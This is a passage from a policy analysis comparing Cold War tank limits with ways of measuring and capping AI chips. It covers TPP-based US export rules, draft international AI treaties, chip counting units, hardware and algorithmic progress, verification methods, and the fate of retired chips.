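The effect of any limit on Ukraine's tanks would also depend on which tanks were counted. Ukraine declared 1,818 tanks under the CFE Treaty in 2017, more than twice the institute's pre-war figure of 858. The difference may be mostly tanks in storage, which the treaty also counted. To get down to 342, Ukraine would have had to remove 516 tanks by the institute's figure but 1,476 by its own declaration.

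## 2022–2026: How rules and proposals measure AI chips

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers, and an AI chip, also called an accelerator, does many of these at once. Developers link thousands of chips together to train a leading model, so chips are an obvious thing to count for anyone who wants to limit training.

Deciding which chips count as AI chips is harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. The draft defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI computation, leaves the details to an annex, and adds that other hardware might be repurposed. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary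 between AI chips and other chips. They therefore propose measuring the total computing speed of a group of chips, and monitoring any group that is fast enough to matter if its owner could use it for AI. The CFE negotiators could not have avoided their arguments over categories this way, because they had no agreed measure that applied to every vehicle.

### Speed, precision and the H100

Chip makers state speed in operations per second, but the figure depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. A chip that works with 8-bit numbers can often do twice as many operations as it can with 16-bit numbers. US export rules allow for this with a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

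TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS means trillions of "multiply-accumulate" steps per second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, so the formula counts it as two operations.

Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, can do 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the result is the same. The formula leaves out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. Including it would roughly double the H100's score, even though that speed doesn't apply to ordinary calculations.

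Dividing another chip's TPP by 15,824 gives its speed in H100-equivalents. The table applies this to five generations or versions of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

| Chip | Announced | Trillion operations a second, 16-bit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 2,000 | 0.13 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 15,824 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 2023 | 989 | 15,824 | 1.00 |
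| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.28 |

The H100 is more than three times as fast as the A100, which Nvidia announced two years earlier. On the US Army's index, the M1 tank scored 31 percent higher than the M60A1. By these measures, counting each item as one, whatever its model, hides much larger differences in performance for chips than it did for tanks.

TPP is also much less subjective than a tank score. Anyone can calculate it from a chip's specifications, and a laboratory can test whether the chip matches them.

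But TPP measures only one quality. The H200 has the same score as the H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it faster. The difference matters because a chip running a large AI model can spend much of its time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters but argue that operations per second matter more overall.

### Export thresholds and the chips built to fit under them

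The US government began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. Its first rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure later named TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with the data rate reduced to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 could still calculate as fast as an H100, and its TPP was more than three times the threshold.

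In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area in square millimetres. The new test was meant to stop buyers from getting round the rule by using more small chips, each below the main threshold.

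The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sets out the resulting thresholds. A chip falls into the upper class if it meets either of these tests:

- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

Chips below those levels fall into a lower class, which the rules also restrict, if they meet either of these:

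- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below the lower class. It performed 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 2,368, about 1 percent under the limit of 2,400. Its area of 814 square millimetres gave it a density of 2.9, too low to meet the second test for that class. Nvidia also gave it 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the H100 had. The H20's TPP was 15 percent of the H100's, but that understated its value for running models.

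The Soviet army had modified MT-LB carriers to take them out of the CFE count, but Nvidia could design a new chip to stay below the threshold and choose which qualities to keep. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for Nvidia's H20 because of how fast it exchanged data with its memory and with other chips, but agreed to allow sales again that summer.

An export rule has an advantage over a treaty because one government can change it alone, whereas changes to the CFE Treaty required consensus.

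### Country limits in TPP

A threshold for each chip determines which models a rule covers but does not limit how many of them a country can have. The January 2025 rule tried to do both. It put most of the world into three groups:

- Companies in 18 close partners of the United States, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy the most advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions.
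- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the territory of Macau remained under the existing strict controls.
- Every other country received an allocation for 2025 to 2027, although data-centre operators that met security requirements could obtain chips separately.

A country's standard allocation was 790 million TPP, which would have covered about 50,000 H100s or about 22,000 of the newer B200s. The allocation was therefore a quality-weighted index in the sense used for tanks, with the score calculated by formula.

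The rule had a separate exception for smaller sales, with a yearly maximum measured in the same unit, TPP. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, a supplier using the exception had to notify the bureau before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, or about 200 H100s or 90 B200s.

The allocations never took effect in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, just before companies were due to start complying. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes the decision not to enforce the rule to protests from industry and American partners about its impact. The choice of TPP as a unit does not seem to have been the main objection.

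The replacement still uses TPP, but it applies the limit to access over the internet. A supplier now needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100-equivalents) to companies based in China or the other restricted places. A data centre with 1,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold.

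The rule adds together data centres that share work through a network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a service over several linked buildings. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Morrison Foerster expects the method of adding up linked sites to be a key issue in companies' comments on the rule.

### Sales counted chip by chip

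The January 2026 rule on direct sales to China combines a quality threshold with an item count. The US government had previously generally presumed it would refuse such sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case decisions for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which would rule out a new design made to fit the thresholds.

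The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, an article from a company that installs data-centre equipment, gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800, 1 percent below the limit. AMD had released the chip long before the rule, so in this case the government probably set the threshold to fit the chip.

For each product, shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, for example, the limit would be 200,000. This is an item count, but it avoids the CFE Treaty's problem of counting old and new models alike because it counts each model separately.

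The exporter must report the chip's TPP, memory and power consumption, and explain any change in its specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory then tests the chips before export, usually by sampling each batch. CFE inspectors had no comparable way to test a tank's overall performance.

Other deals count chips without defining them so narrowly. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the United States had reached a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027. One year's supply would be ten times the standard three-year allocation under the withdrawn rule if the chips were H100s, and about 23 times if they were B200s. Because the agreement covers Nvidia's "most advanced" chips, the same annual number would bring in more computing speed as Nvidia released new models.

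The Commerce Department was more specific in November 2025, when it approved purchases by G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Because the limit named a model and included the word "equivalent", it was closer to a limit on performance than to the item count it resembled. The department still needed a way to calculate how many GB300s a given number of other chips equaled.

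### The units in treaty proposals

All these limits come from US export policy. No international agreement appears to limit how many AI chips or how much computing speed a country may have, and there is no public sign that governments are negotiating one. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither report mentions a limit on chips.

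Researchers have written more detailed proposals. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ total operations and require approval for those above 10²².

The draft also requires monitoring for chips at one location, or linked closely enough to work together, if they exceed 16 H100s in total speed or total memory (1,280 gigabytes). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals.

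The limit on speed makes a secret training run slow. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. Real training rarely runs at full speed, and at half speed it would take four years. But the same chips could reach 10²² in about a week at full speed. The hardware limit is therefore much better at preventing banned training runs than at preventing smaller runs that lack the required approval.

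The memory test greatly lowers the limit for some chips. The table shows how many chips of one model could stay together without monitoring under each test. The lower number in each row is the actual limit.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Allowed by speed | Allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| MI325X | 256 GB | 12 | 5 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 106 | 13 |

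If the draft measured only speed, an owner could keep 106 H20s together without monitoring. The memory test reduces that number to 13. The test therefore covers much of the capability Nvidia left in the H20 when it reduced the chip's TPP, but Scher and colleagues included it mainly to prevent secret training spread across several small groups of chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four specified thresholds. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, these were *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button", all from 2025. The table converts their limits on speed into H100s, assuming 16-bit operations.

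| Proposal | Total training banned above | Hardware regulated above | Hardware banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 16 H100s | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ operations | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ operations | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |

The thresholds for regulation vary by a factor of more than 60, but none is a plain number of chips. The proposals agree much more on what to measure than on how much to allow. Two of the eight, by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would also cap chip production.

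A low threshold is harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment, if nobody is trying to hide them. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container. An agreement with a threshold of 16 would therefore need other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory.

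A fixed threshold in H100s could also become too high as better training methods let developers do more with the same hardware. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the head of its technical body immediately change the size of the largest group of chips that can go unmonitored, if delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This is faster than the CFE Treaty's procedure, but either country could still veto a lasting change.

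### What counts as one chip

A cap on the number of chips also needs to define a chip. Manufacturers print circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer, which they normally cut into rectangular dies. They then mount one or more dies in a package, which customers usually call a chip. An H100 package has one main computing die, and a B200 package has two.

A B200 package is 2.28 times as fast as an H100, but it contains two dies, each only 14 percent faster than an H100, and would count as two items under a limit on dies. Most of the apparent improvement between generations therefore came from putting two dies in one package. If a treaty counted packages, manufacturers would have a reason to put more dies in each one. Counting dies instead would encourage them to make each die as large and fast as possible.

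Nvidia has counted both packages and dies in its product names. Its Blackwell rack, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 packages containing 144 computing dies. In March 2025 the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had been a mistake to call each Blackwell package one GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual name for Nvidia's chips). He announced that the next generation's rack, also with 72 packages, would be called the Vera Rubin NVL144. In January 2026 Nvidia presented that rack as the Vera Rubin NVL72.

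Under a cap of 7,200 chips, a country could own 100 of these racks if the treaty counted packages but only 50 if it counted dies. A limit set in TPP would avoid this problem because the rack's total speed does not depend on how Nvidia names its parts.

The name GB300 is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to a module that combines one general-purpose processor with two AI chip packages, each with two computing dies. Permission to buy 35,000 GB300s could therefore cover 35,000 modules, containing 70,000 packages and 140,000 dies. The Commerce Department presumably meant 35,000 packages, but a treaty would have to state which unit it counts.

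Even a performance limit needs a precise definition. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second or a TPP of 15,824. The two definitions agree for the H100 but not for every newer chip. The AI chip in a GB300 can do about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 2.5 times as many as an H100. But Nvidia designed it to be especially fast with 4-bit numbers, at about 15,000 trillion operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 60,000, or 3.8 times that of an H100. The draft would have to choose one definition. Leaving memory aside, an unmonitored group could contain six of these chips under the 16-bit definition but only four under the TPP definition.

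The American company Cerebras uses almost a whole wafer as one processor instead of cutting it into separate dies. Its WSE-3 has an area of 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times that of an H100's main die. Cerebras advertises a speed of 125,000 trillion operations a second, which may include gains that TPP leaves out. Even at a tenth of that speed, one WSE-3 would match about 13 H100s, yet it would count as one chip whether a treaty counted packages or dies.

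## What a fixed number of AI chips permits as hardware improves

Suppose an agreement lets a country own 100,000 AI chips and counts old and new models alike. The amount of computing this cap permits depends on which chips the country buys. For each Nvidia model listed, the table gives the total speed of 100,000 chips in H100-equivalents. The last column shows how many chips of that model would fit under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents instead.

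| Chip | Introduced | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | Total speed of 100,000 chips (H100-equivalents) | Chips allowed by 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 31,500 | 317,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 227,500 | 44,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 404,400 | 24,700 |

The speeds come from Nvidia's A100 datasheet, its specifications for eight-chip boards, and its page on the Rubin, its newest data-centre chip on sale. They again leave out any gain from skipping zeros.

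The same cap of 100,000 chips therefore permits almost 13 times as much computing with Rubins as with A100s. Nvidia is working with a Japanese company, Noetra, on a data centre with 27,500 Rubins. That is little more than a quarter of a 100,000-chip cap, but it is equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, which would exceed the performance cap.

### How replacement raises the total

The total speed of a stock of chips is the number of chips multiplied by their average speed:

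C = N × s

A cap on chips fixes their number but not their speed, so total computing power rises each time an owner replaces a chip with a faster one. The increase equals the difference in speed between the two chips.

Estimates of how fast new chips improve vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that 16-bit speed grows 36 percent a year across hardware from many makers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, looked only at Nvidia's data-centre chips and found that their 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, a growth rate of about 62 percent a year. They think some other studies find lower rates by giving too much weight to rarely used hardware. Those studies also treat tensor cores, the circuits for multiplying grids of numbers that Nvidia added in 2017, as a separate trend. The improvement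 from the A100 to the Rubin works out at 53 percent a year, between the two estimates.

The higher rate may be the better guide for a cap on packages, because Del Sozzo and colleagues count a package with several dies as one chip.

The next table starts with 100,000 chips, each as fast as an H100. Each year the owner replaces the oldest fifth with the newest model on sale. If new chips get 36 percent faster each year, the total computing power after one year equals that of 80,000 × 1.00 + 20,000 × 1.36 = 107,200 H100s.

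| Years | Total if new chips improve 36% a year | Total if new chips improve 62% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 107,200 | 112,400 |
| 2 | 124,200 | 144,900 |
| 3 | 154,500 | 209,900 |
| 4 | 202,900 | 327,700 |
| 5 | 276,000 | 530,800 |

The total rises slowly at first because most of the original chips are still in use. By the fifth year they have all been replaced, and after that the total grows as fast as the chips improve, by 36 or 62 percent a year.

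Tanks improved far more slowly than chips have. If the M1's 31 percent lead over the M60A1 on the US Army's index took about 15 years to achieve, tanks gained less than 2 percent a year. At Epoch AI's rate, chips gain 31 percent in under 11 months. The index may have undervalued the newer tanks. But even a score of 4, roughly what the M1A1 would have needed to match the Iraqi tanks at 73 Easting, would only equal the difference between an H100 and a Rubin.

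Armies also replaced tanks more slowly. Poland was still scrapping T-55s in 1992, and American Marines fought with M60A1s in 1991. Buyers of AI chips switch models within a couple of years. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and H200 accounted for about 86 percent of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2023 and about 1 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

These figures cover purchases by buyers without a cap, who can keep their old chips running alongside the new ones. They don't measure how quickly a capped owner would replace its chips, so the rate of one-fifth a year is an assumption. An owner with enough money could replace them much faster. Replacing 100,000 H100s with the same number of Rubins all at once would quadruple the owner's total computing power.

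### Which chips an owner would keep and buy

An owner at the cap has to give up a chip for every one it buys, and would give up its slowest chips first, as states did with their oldest tanks. It would also be hard to correct a cap later by lowering it, because owners would again give up their slowest chips.

After five years at the 36 percent rate, the stock totals 276,000 H100-equivalents, with an average speed of 2.76. To bring the total back to 100,000, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 22,000 chips, because the owner would keep its fastest ones. Dividing 100,000 by the average speed gives a cap of about 36,200 chips, but the 36,200 fastest chips add up to about 149,000 H100-equivalents.

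The cap would also affect what owners buy, but its effect on Nvidia's customers would be limited because most would choose the newer chip even without a cap. The M-1's high price gave an army short of money a reason to stay with the M-60, but chip buyers have no such reason to stay with older chips. Based on Epoch AI's figures, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100 and has 3.8 times the TPP.

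The effect would be larger for companies that use many smaller, cheaper chips. Google's TPU v6e is slightly slower than an H100, but Epoch AI estimates that it delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar. This comparison favors Google because the estimate uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners and leaves out any profit margin for Google itself. Under a cap on the number of chips, a TPU v6e would count the same as a Rubin, which is more than four times as fast. Google would have to switch to larger chips or accept much less computing power than a competitor with the same allowance.

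Any owner would want the largest package that counts as one chip. A Rubin package has two computing dies, each about twice as fast as an H100's, so applying the same numerical limit to dies instead of packages would halve the total computing power allowed.

Manufacturing difficulties put some limit on how many dies a package can hold. Nvidia had planned a package called Rubin Ultra with four computing dies, but has reportedly gone back to two because of concerns about manufacturing (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). If the report is right, Nvidia made that choice when customers could buy as many packages as they could afford. If a treaty limited the number of packages, customers would pay more for each extra die inside one, and Nvidia would have a stronger reason to solve the manufacturing problems.

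### What a performance total leaves out

A cap on total performance removes these incentives, since four H100s and one Rubin score about the same. But it gives owners a new incentive to look for chips that are good at whatever the score leaves out. Each stock in this table scores 100,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits.

| Stock | Chips | Memory (petabytes) | Memory speed (petabytes a second) | 8-bit operations a second (quintillions) |
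|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB version | 317,000 | 25 | 650 | 198 |
| H100 | 100,000 | 8.0 | 340 | 198 |
| H200 | 100,000 | 14 | 480 | 198 |
| Rubin | 24,700 | 7.1 | 470 | 433 |

The Rubins have slightly less memory than the H100s, but they can do more than twice as many 8-bit operations. The old A100s have by far the most memory, but few owners would choose them because they would use the most electricity and linking 317,000 chips is much harder than linking 24,700.

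Memory matters more with each generation because it improves more slowly than calculation. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, for the fastest Nvidia chip of each year, 16-bit calculation speed grew 68.7 percent a year while memory speed grew 29.6 percent. A performance total therefore probably overstates how much better a stock of newer chips is at work that depends on moving data, such as running large models.

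The choice of number format affects the Rubin's score even more than the GB300's. A Rubin is 4.0 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits and 8.8 times as fast at 8 bits. Its TPP, which is based on the chip's best format, is also 8.8 times the H100's. A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would allow 24,700 Rubins if the treaty used 16-bit speed but only 11,300 if it used TPP.

Nvidia's projections suggest that TPP reflects improvements in training better than 16-bit speed does. The company expects that training a very large model in a month would take a quarter as many Rubins as GB200s, the chips in its previous generation of racks. A Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 by TPP, but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. The forecast may be optimistic, since it comes from the manufacturer and covers one kind of model, but if it is right, the 16-bit ratio understates the gain by a factor of 2.5.

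A treaty tied to a single number format could become badly outdated. Suppose the negotiators had chosen 8-bit whole numbers, which both the A100 and the H100 handle well. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists the Rubin at only 250 trillion operations a second in that format, because the company now favours 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. The Rubin would score about an eighth as much as an H100 and less than half as much as an A100.

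Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, and Nvidia lists 3,000 for the Rubin. Nvidia's preliminary datasheet in June listed 3,600, along with memory 15 percent faster than the current figure. The calculation speeds were the same in both versions, so the faster one would have scored no higher under a performance limit.

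Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would leave memory and link speeds out of the main limit because they are complex and vary too much, and use them only for secondary checks. That seems reasonable for memory speed, but link speed may deserve its own rule, since a country could connect its chips differently after inspectors left. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a rule under which a group of, say, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow connection to everything outside. The slow connection could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger flow of data needed to join a big training run.

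### Better algorithms, and limits that fall over time

Limits on hardware do not account for improvements in algorithms, which let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing needed to reach a given performance level had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of roughly five to 14 months.

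If the compute needed for a given task halves every eight months, the same chips could do the work of 2.8 times as many after a year. To offset this, a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 12,500 in two years, or to about 30,500 at the slow end of the range. At either rate, better algorithms would loosen a performance cap faster than replacing old chips loosened the chip cap in the earlier example.

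Algorithmic progress might be slower under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the past gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Improvements that help small runs as much as large ones added up to much less. If that is right, the eight-month figure would exaggerate the problem for an agreement that kept training runs small, but it would still matter for one that allowed runs near today's largest.

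Scher and colleagues expect the problem to affect their own draft agreement. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, only four times the limit in their draft. By the time an agreement took effect, they expect models trained at the limit to be more capable than models trained with the same number of operations today, possibly much more. They would therefore also restrict research on algorithms and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and it is hard to see how inspectors could be confident that nobody had found a better algorithm.

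Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limits instead. A panel of experts would meet regularly and test new models on a broad set of tasks. When a model reached a given level of performance with less computing power than the previous best, the panel could lower the threshold. They cite the EU's AI Act as a precedent for acting quickly, because it lets the European Commission update its computing thresholds without the full approval of the European Parliament.

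The proposal leaves some hard questions open, including which tests to use. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a large safety margin because such tests are still imprecise. The plan also depends on developers letting the panel see their most efficient models. A developer that hid an improvement could keep using the old, higher limit.

The parties could avoid arguing over each reduction by agreeing on a schedule in advance. For example, the treaty could lower the limit by a third every year unless all parties agree to stop. The parties might choose the wrong rate, but a state that wanted a looser limit could no longer get one by blocking decisions.

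### Choosing between the units

The table compares five ways to write a limit. The last column shows how much more 16-bit computing each would allow if an owner replaced all its H100s with Rubins.

| Limit | What an inspector checks | What the parties must renegotiate | Increase from H100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Serial numbers | The number, as chips get faster | 4.0 times |
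| Number of each model | Serial numbers and models | A number for each new model | None until they agree |
| Total performance | Serial numbers and models, with speed tests on samples | The formula, if chips change in kind | None |
| Electrical power | Meters and power lines | The megawatts, as chips use less power per operation | About 1.6 times |
| Number of chips, with a maximum speed for each | Serial numbers and models, with speed tests on samples | The maximum, if they want faster chips | None: Rubins excluded if the maximum is a B200's speed |

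Inspectors would do much the same work for every option except power. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They think governments could start this immediately, whereas most of the more technical methods they review need years of research. Once inspectors have recorded which models are present, they can calculate total performance by multiplying the number of each model by its performance score and adding the results. A performance limit therefore requires little extra inspection, and most of the difficulty is in agreeing on the scores.

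Labels alone might not distinguish similar models, such as the H800 and the H100, so inspectors might also need to test samples.

**A separate number for each model** avoids scores. A number for each generation would be too broad, because Nvidia's Hopper generation includes both the H100 and the much slower H20. The parties would also need a default rule for new models. If a new chip was unlimited until they agreed on a number, an owner could buy as many as it liked during the talks, but if the chip was banned until then, any party could keep it banned by refusing to agree on a number.

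**A limit on power** is useful because large amounts of electricity are hard to hide. It also loosens more slowly than a limit on the number of chips as hardware improves. An H100 uses about 700 watts, and Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts for a Rubin in one of its systems. The 70 megawatts that 100,000 H100s need would run about 38,900 Rubins, which would match about 157,000 H100s in 16-bit performance.

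This may understate the long-run trend. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a 40 percent annual gain in energy efficiency, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found 55 percent for the fastest Nvidia chips. The Rubin's gain since the H100 is only about 12 percent a year at 16 bits but about 36 percent at 8 bits, because most of its improvement is in shorter number formats.

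A power limit has two other weaknesses. It applies only to chips that are running, so a country could store extra chips and switch them on later. Inspectors also cannot easily use a meter to distinguish AI from other computing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell from power use alone what a chip was doing if a government was trying to deceive them.

**A count with a maximum speed** would limit total computing power without anybody adding up scores. If the country could own 100,000 chips, none faster than a B200, it could never have more than 227,500 H100-equivalents. Owners would move towards the maximum speed, and manufacturers would probably design chips just below it with more memory, as Nvidia did with the H20. But the parties would know the largest possible total when they signed.

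A maximum speed would also work better than a plain chip count if the parties deadlocked, because it would continue to exclude newer chips. Under a plain count, the same number of chips would provide more computing power as hardware improved, unless the parties agreed to lower the cap. But a maximum speed would prevent anyone from using the newer chips for harmless work, even though they need less energy per operation.

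A total performance limit seems the best choice for a long agreement if the parties can adjust the formula and the total. It would let owners modernise without increasing the computing they control, and it would not favour large packages. A count with a maximum speed is a good second choice if the parties cannot agree on a formula.

### The best case for a plain count

The case for a plain count is strongest when an agreement is short. Each chip has its own serial number, so two governments can compare lists without first agreeing on how many H100-equivalents a Rubin counts as. If owners replaced a fifth of their chips each year, total computing power would rise by only 7 to 12 percent in the first year and by 24 to 45 percent over two years. The two definitions of an H100-equivalent differ by more than a factor of two for the Rubin, so agreeing on a score could take longer than the agreement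 was meant to last.

That argument fails if owners can replace their whole stock at once. The parties could prevent upgrades without scoring chips, by listing every chip at the start and allowing owners to replace each one only with another of the same model. Fixing the number of chips would then also fix their total speed.

Such a rule could not last many years. Chips break, and by the end of 2025 buyers were spending very little on H100s and H200s, so replacements of the same model would become hard to find. The parties would have to let owners install newer chips, and then decide how many old chips each new one was worth.

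## Where replaced AI chips go

Under a cap on the number of chips, an owner must give up an old chip for every new one, but the old chip usually still works. If the owner sells it, the buyer may be a state, company or group that the cap does not cover.

Suppose a country holds 100,000 A100s, the most its cap allows, and replaces 20,000 of them a year. An A100 is about 0.32 times as fast as an H100, so about 6,300 H100-equivalents leave the capped stock each year, or about 31,500 over five years. The country never has more than 100,000 chips, but by then up to 200,000 could be running worldwide, including those it replaced. If the country started with H100s instead, 20,000 H100-equivalents would leave each year.

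How much this matters depends on what an agreement is meant to prevent. Running at half speed, 6,300 H100-equivalents could do 10²⁴ operations in less than four days. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training above that level. Reaching 10²⁷ operations, the limit in two looser proposals, would take about ten years. These are upper limits on a buyer's computing power, since they assume that all the chips still work and that one buyer collects a whole year's supply.

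### How long the chips last

*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that large data centres typically retire a chip about three years after delivery, when its warranty ends. The operators of Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, run their chips intensively for five to six years and then use them for lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). In their accounts, companies assume a lifespan between these two. Since January 2025, Amazon has spread the cost of some of its servers over five years, and Meta has spread the cost of most of its over five and a half.

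Available failure data suggest that faults interrupt work but do not quickly reduce a stock of chips. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 Nvidia chips at the University of Illinois over two and a half years. The servers were available 99.5 percent of the time, and operators could clear many of the errors by resetting a chip or restarting its server. The researchers estimated that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to work around failures. They measured errors and downtime, so their results do not show how many chips would still work after eight or ten years.

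Cao and colleagues have more direct evidence about old chips. They built a cluster of 128 used V100s, a model Nvidia announced in 2017, and ran it for a year. They first tested the chips under load, discarded the unsuitable ones and kept about 10 percent extra as spares.

### What an old chip is worth

The table uses Cao and colleagues' prices from March 2026. Each power figure is Nvidia's listed maximum for the chip alone, divided by the chip's 16-bit speed.

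| Chip | Price | Price per H100-equivalent | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, used | $60 | About $500 | 2,400 |
| A100, used | $1,900 to $5,800 | $6,000 to $18,400 | 1,300 |
| H100, used | $18,500 | $18,500 | 700 |
| B200, new | $75,000 | $33,000 | 440 |

The lower A100 price is for the version with 40 gigabytes of memory, and the higher one is probably for the 80-gigabyte version. The B200 price is one-eighth of the price of a complete server, so it includes a share of the cost of the server's other parts.

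A V100 cost $10,000 when it came out and has lost more than 99 percent of its value. The 40-gigabyte A100 has lost 84 percent. Both lost value faster as they aged.

Old chips lose value partly because they use more electricity for each calculation. An A100 needs almost three times as much as a B200. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one H100-equivalent continuously for a year costs about $1,100 with A100s and about $390 with B200s. But that saving of roughly $700 a year would not justify paying $33,000 for the newer hardware.

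A large data centre has a stronger reason to replace its old chips if it cannot get more power or space. With the same electricity supply, B200s could do almost three times as much work as A100s. A cap on the number of chips adds another reason, because each old chip counts towards the cap and takes the place of a faster one. An owner under a cap would therefore retire chips that a buyer with spare electricity and no cap would still find worth running.

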